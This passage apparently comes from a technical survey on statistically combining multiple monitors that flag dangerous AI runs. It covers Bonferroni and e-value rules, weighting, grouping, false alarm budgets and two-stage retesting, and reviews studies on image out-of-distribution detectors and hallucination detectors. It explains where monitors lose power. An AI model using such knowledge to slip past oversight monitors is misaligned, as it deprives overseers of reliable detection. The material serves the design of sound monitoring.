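A team may have no comparable safe systems to use as a reference set. If the new system is much more capable than any earlier one, or does a new kind of work, it may rank as unusual for harmless reasons, and no combination rule can fix that. The team then needs p-values or e-values based on something else, such as a stated limit on how often a safe system complies with harmful requests.

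Bonferroni's rule and averages of e-values can still combine individually valid results in these cases. A team can also calibrate jointly where it has complete data and use Bonferroni's rule where it doesn't. For example, if two laboratories have ten monitors each, each laboratory can combine its monitors' scores into one and rank that score against its own safe runs. The alarm goes off if either laboratory's p-value is at most 1 in 20,000. Each laboratory then needs about 20,000 safe runs, instead of the 200,000 it would need if Bonferroni's rule were applied to all twenty monitors separately.

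### Weights fixed in advance

Dividing the false alarm budget unequally, as in section 3, can also recover some power, and it needs no reference data on dependence. Suppose the team gives one of the twenty monitors half of the 1% budget and divides the rest equally among the other nineteen. The table shows how often this detects danger that raises a single monitor's score by three standard deviations, if the monitors are independent.

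| Weights | Bonferroni | Average of likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 39% | 15% |
| Half on the monitor that reacts | 67% | 40% |
| Half on a monitor that doesn't react | 33% | 11% |

With Bonferroni's rule, a wrong guess loses 6 points and a right one gains 28, so guessing is worthwhile if the team has even a modest chance of picking the right monitor. Weights help because detection depends more on the logarithm of the budget than on the budget itself, so cutting a monitor's share roughly in half raises the required score only from 3.29 to 3.47.

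The team must choose the weights before it sees the results, but it can base them on earlier systems or on models that researchers trained to misbehave. If those models behave differently from a truly dangerous system, the weights may be poor, but the limit on the false alarm rate still holds.

### Grouping e-values

Independence between some of the monitors can also help. The five likelihood ratios in section 5 were 40, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, with an average of 10.2. Suppose the first three come from one batch of transcripts and the last two from a separate batch that is independent of it. The team can average within each batch and multiply the results:

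(40 + 6 + 3)/3 × (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 16.3 × 1 = 16.3.

Averaging needs no assumption about dependence within a batch, and multiplying needs only independence between batches. The result is well above 10.2 because the weak batch no longer dilutes the strong one, but it is still below the 20 needed at the 5% level.

Grouping can also reduce the evidence. If the last two likelihood ratios were 0.6 and 0.2, their average would be 0.4 and the product would be 6.5, while the plain average of all five would be 10.0.

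The groups must follow from how the team collected the data. Otherwise, a team could put 40 and 0.5 in one group and the other three values in another, and report 20.25 × 3.5 = 70.9. The batches must also be independent for the particular system under test. Fresh prompts alone don't guarantee this, as the weekly example in section 5 showed.

### A larger false alarm budget

Accepting a higher false alarm rate is a simpler way to raise power than any combination rule. The table uses the earlier case, where danger raises every score by one standard deviation and all the correlations are 0.5.

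| False alarm budget | Detection, Bonferroni | Detection, Stouffer with the true correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 17% |
| 5% | 27% | 40% |
| 10% | 37% | 54% |

Bonferroni's rule at the 5% level detects more dangerous runs than the best possible test at 1%. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on how common danger is and how bad each error is. Suppose one run in a hundred is dangerous. Moving Bonferroni's rule from 1% to 5% adds at most about 4 false alarms per hundred safe runs and detects about 16 more of every hundred dangerous ones. The change is worthwhile if a missed danger is at least 25 times as bad as a false alarm. For a move from 5% to 10%, a missed danger would have to be about 48 times as bad.

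For severe dangers, the ratio could be far higher, so a 1% level chosen by habit may be much too strict. The practical limit on the level is usually how many alarms people can review. A team that screens 10,000 safe runs a day would have up to 100 false alarms to review at 1% and up to 500 at 5%.

The team can reduce this burden by retesting a system after the first alarm instead of immediately judging it dangerous. Suppose it screens at a 10% false alarm rate, then applies the monitors to a fresh run of each flagged system at the same rate. If the two runs are independent given the system, the overall false alarm rate is 1%. With two stages, a Stouffer test using the known correlation would detect 54% × 54% = 29% of dangerous systems, compared with 17% for a single test at 1%. Only a tenth of the safe systems need the extra run. The calculation fails for a safe system with a lasting quirk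 that makes false alarms more likely in both runs.

### Measured comparisons on AI detectors

Few researchers have compared combination rules on AI detectors, and most of the comparisons concern image classifiers. The detectors flag out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the training data. The null hypothesis is that an image resembles the training data, and rejecting that hypothesis raises an alarm.

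In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) computed a p-value from each of several layers of a classifier and combined the p-values with five rules. Two of these were the Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli procedures, which amount to Simes's and Hommel's rules, respectively, when the question is only whether to reject at all. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that four of the rules detected while correctly accepting about 95% of familiar ones. The familiar images came from the standard collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the results are averages over five collections of unfamiliar images.

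| Rule | Detection, CIFAR-10 | Detection, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer alone | 75.9% | 32.2% |
| Simes | 89.3% | 54.4% |
| Hommel | 89.4% | 54.5% |
| Cauchy | 90.5% | 58.4% |
| Fisher | 92.5% | 65.2% |

Every rule detected far more than the last layer alone, and Fisher's formula did best even though layers of one network are hardly independent. Its lead can't come from extra false alarms, since the measure holds the false alarm rate at about 5% for every rule. The comparison is therefore between formulas under something like joint calibration. Simes's and Hommel's rules differ only by a constant factor, so they should perform alike once their thresholds give the same false alarm rate, and they do. This means the table doesn't show how much detection power Hommel's rule loses in exchange for its guarantee.

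The same work includes a less reliable experiment on another network. Its figures for Hommel's rule are identical for two different underlying scores, probably because of a copying error.

Reehorst and Schniter combined 24 scores per image, six basic scores for each of four rotations. They compared six formulas by the probability that a random unfamiliar image looks more suspicious than a random familiar one. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images, this probability averaged 0.967 for Fisher's and Stouffer's formulas, 0.956 for Simes's and 0.955 for Bonferroni's. Bonferroni's formula misordered about a third more pairs than Stouffer's. At a false alarm rate of 5%, Stouffer's formula had the highest average detection rate on CIFAR-10, and Fisher's tied for the highest when the familiar images were photographs of house numbers.

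Reehorst and Schniter's own formula, a generalised likelihood ratio test, performed about as well as Fisher's and Stouffer's. It squares each score that strongly suggests an unfamiliar image and gives the others only a small linear weight. A single very suspicious score therefore counts for more than in Stouffer's formula, while several moderate ones can still add up. The derivation assumes independent scores, which they don't expect in practice. This assumption affects only how well the formula performs, because they can set the threshold by joint calibration.

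In both studies the evidence was probably spread over many scores, since an unfamiliar image is likely to look odd in several layers or rotations. That favours sums over the smallest p-value, as in the case where every monitor reacts a little. Older results are consistent with this. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a test based on Bonferroni's rule generally detects less than one based on the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) combined two statistics with a correlation of −0.014, and Fisher's method did better than the harmonic mean, as theory predicts for two nearly independent results. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) pooled 14 scores with established methods for combining p-values and added a correction because p-values from several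 tests on one sample are often correlated.

In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) combined four scores for detecting a language model's confident but wrong answers. All four measure, in different ways, how much twenty answers to the same question disagree, so they are bound to be related. They converted each score to a rank p-value and applied a version of Hommel's rule. The table averages their results over eight settings (four language models, each tested on two sets of questions) at a false alarm rate of 10%.

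| Method | Average detection | Lowest detection in any setting |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 67.2% | 50.5% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 75.4% | 56.3% |
| Spectral eigenvalue | 75.4% | 61.1% |
| All four combined | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The combination was the best method in three of the eight settings and never the worst. On average it beat the best single scores by less than one point, and its lowest result was below that of the spectral eigenvalue. It mainly protects a team that doesn't know which score to trust from choosing a bad one. Lexical similarity, for example, was the best score for two models on one set of questions and the worst for all four on the other.

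These results don't show how many detections a worst-case guarantee loses either, because Li and colleagues chose the constant in Hommel's rule empirically to meet the false alarm requirement. In effect, they tested Simes's formula with a calibrated threshold. For four scores, Hommel's factor is 2.08, so keeping it would have meant applying Simes's rule at about 4.8% instead of 10%, with fewer detections.

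Their setting also shows how much data separate calibration can take. The theoretical guarantee requires a reference set large enough for all the thresholds to be accurate at once. Suppose a team wants to be 90% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 10%, and accepts thresholds 1.2 times as strict as nominal. The team would need about 17,000 questions that the model answers correctly, by their formula. Each of the two datasets contained 2,500 to 3,700 such questions, and the main experiments used 1,000. Ranking one combined score with the same margin and confidence would take about 500 questions.

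Li and colleagues also tried a reference set of 3,000 questions drawn from both datasets. Detection improved slightly in most cases, but for one model it fell from 81.7% to 78.1% on one dataset. Adding questions of a different kind gives more data but breaks exchangeability, so the false alarm rate for any one kind of question is no longer guaranteed.

Comparisons for jailbreak detectors and agent monitors are scarcer still. Schirmer and colleagues, whose monitors section 8 described, list combining several signals as future work. Their results suggest that a better signal may improve detection more than a better combination rule. On mathematics problems solved by Mistral-7B, they replaced a dedicated verifier's score with the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation. At a target false alarm rate of about 30%, the verifier's score detected over 90% of wrong solutions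 and the token probabilities about 50%. The differences between combination rules in the image studies were mostly much smaller than this gap. Those studies and the hallucination experiments also used false alarm rates of 5% or 10%, so they offer little guidance to a team that can tolerate only one false alarm in 10,000 runs.
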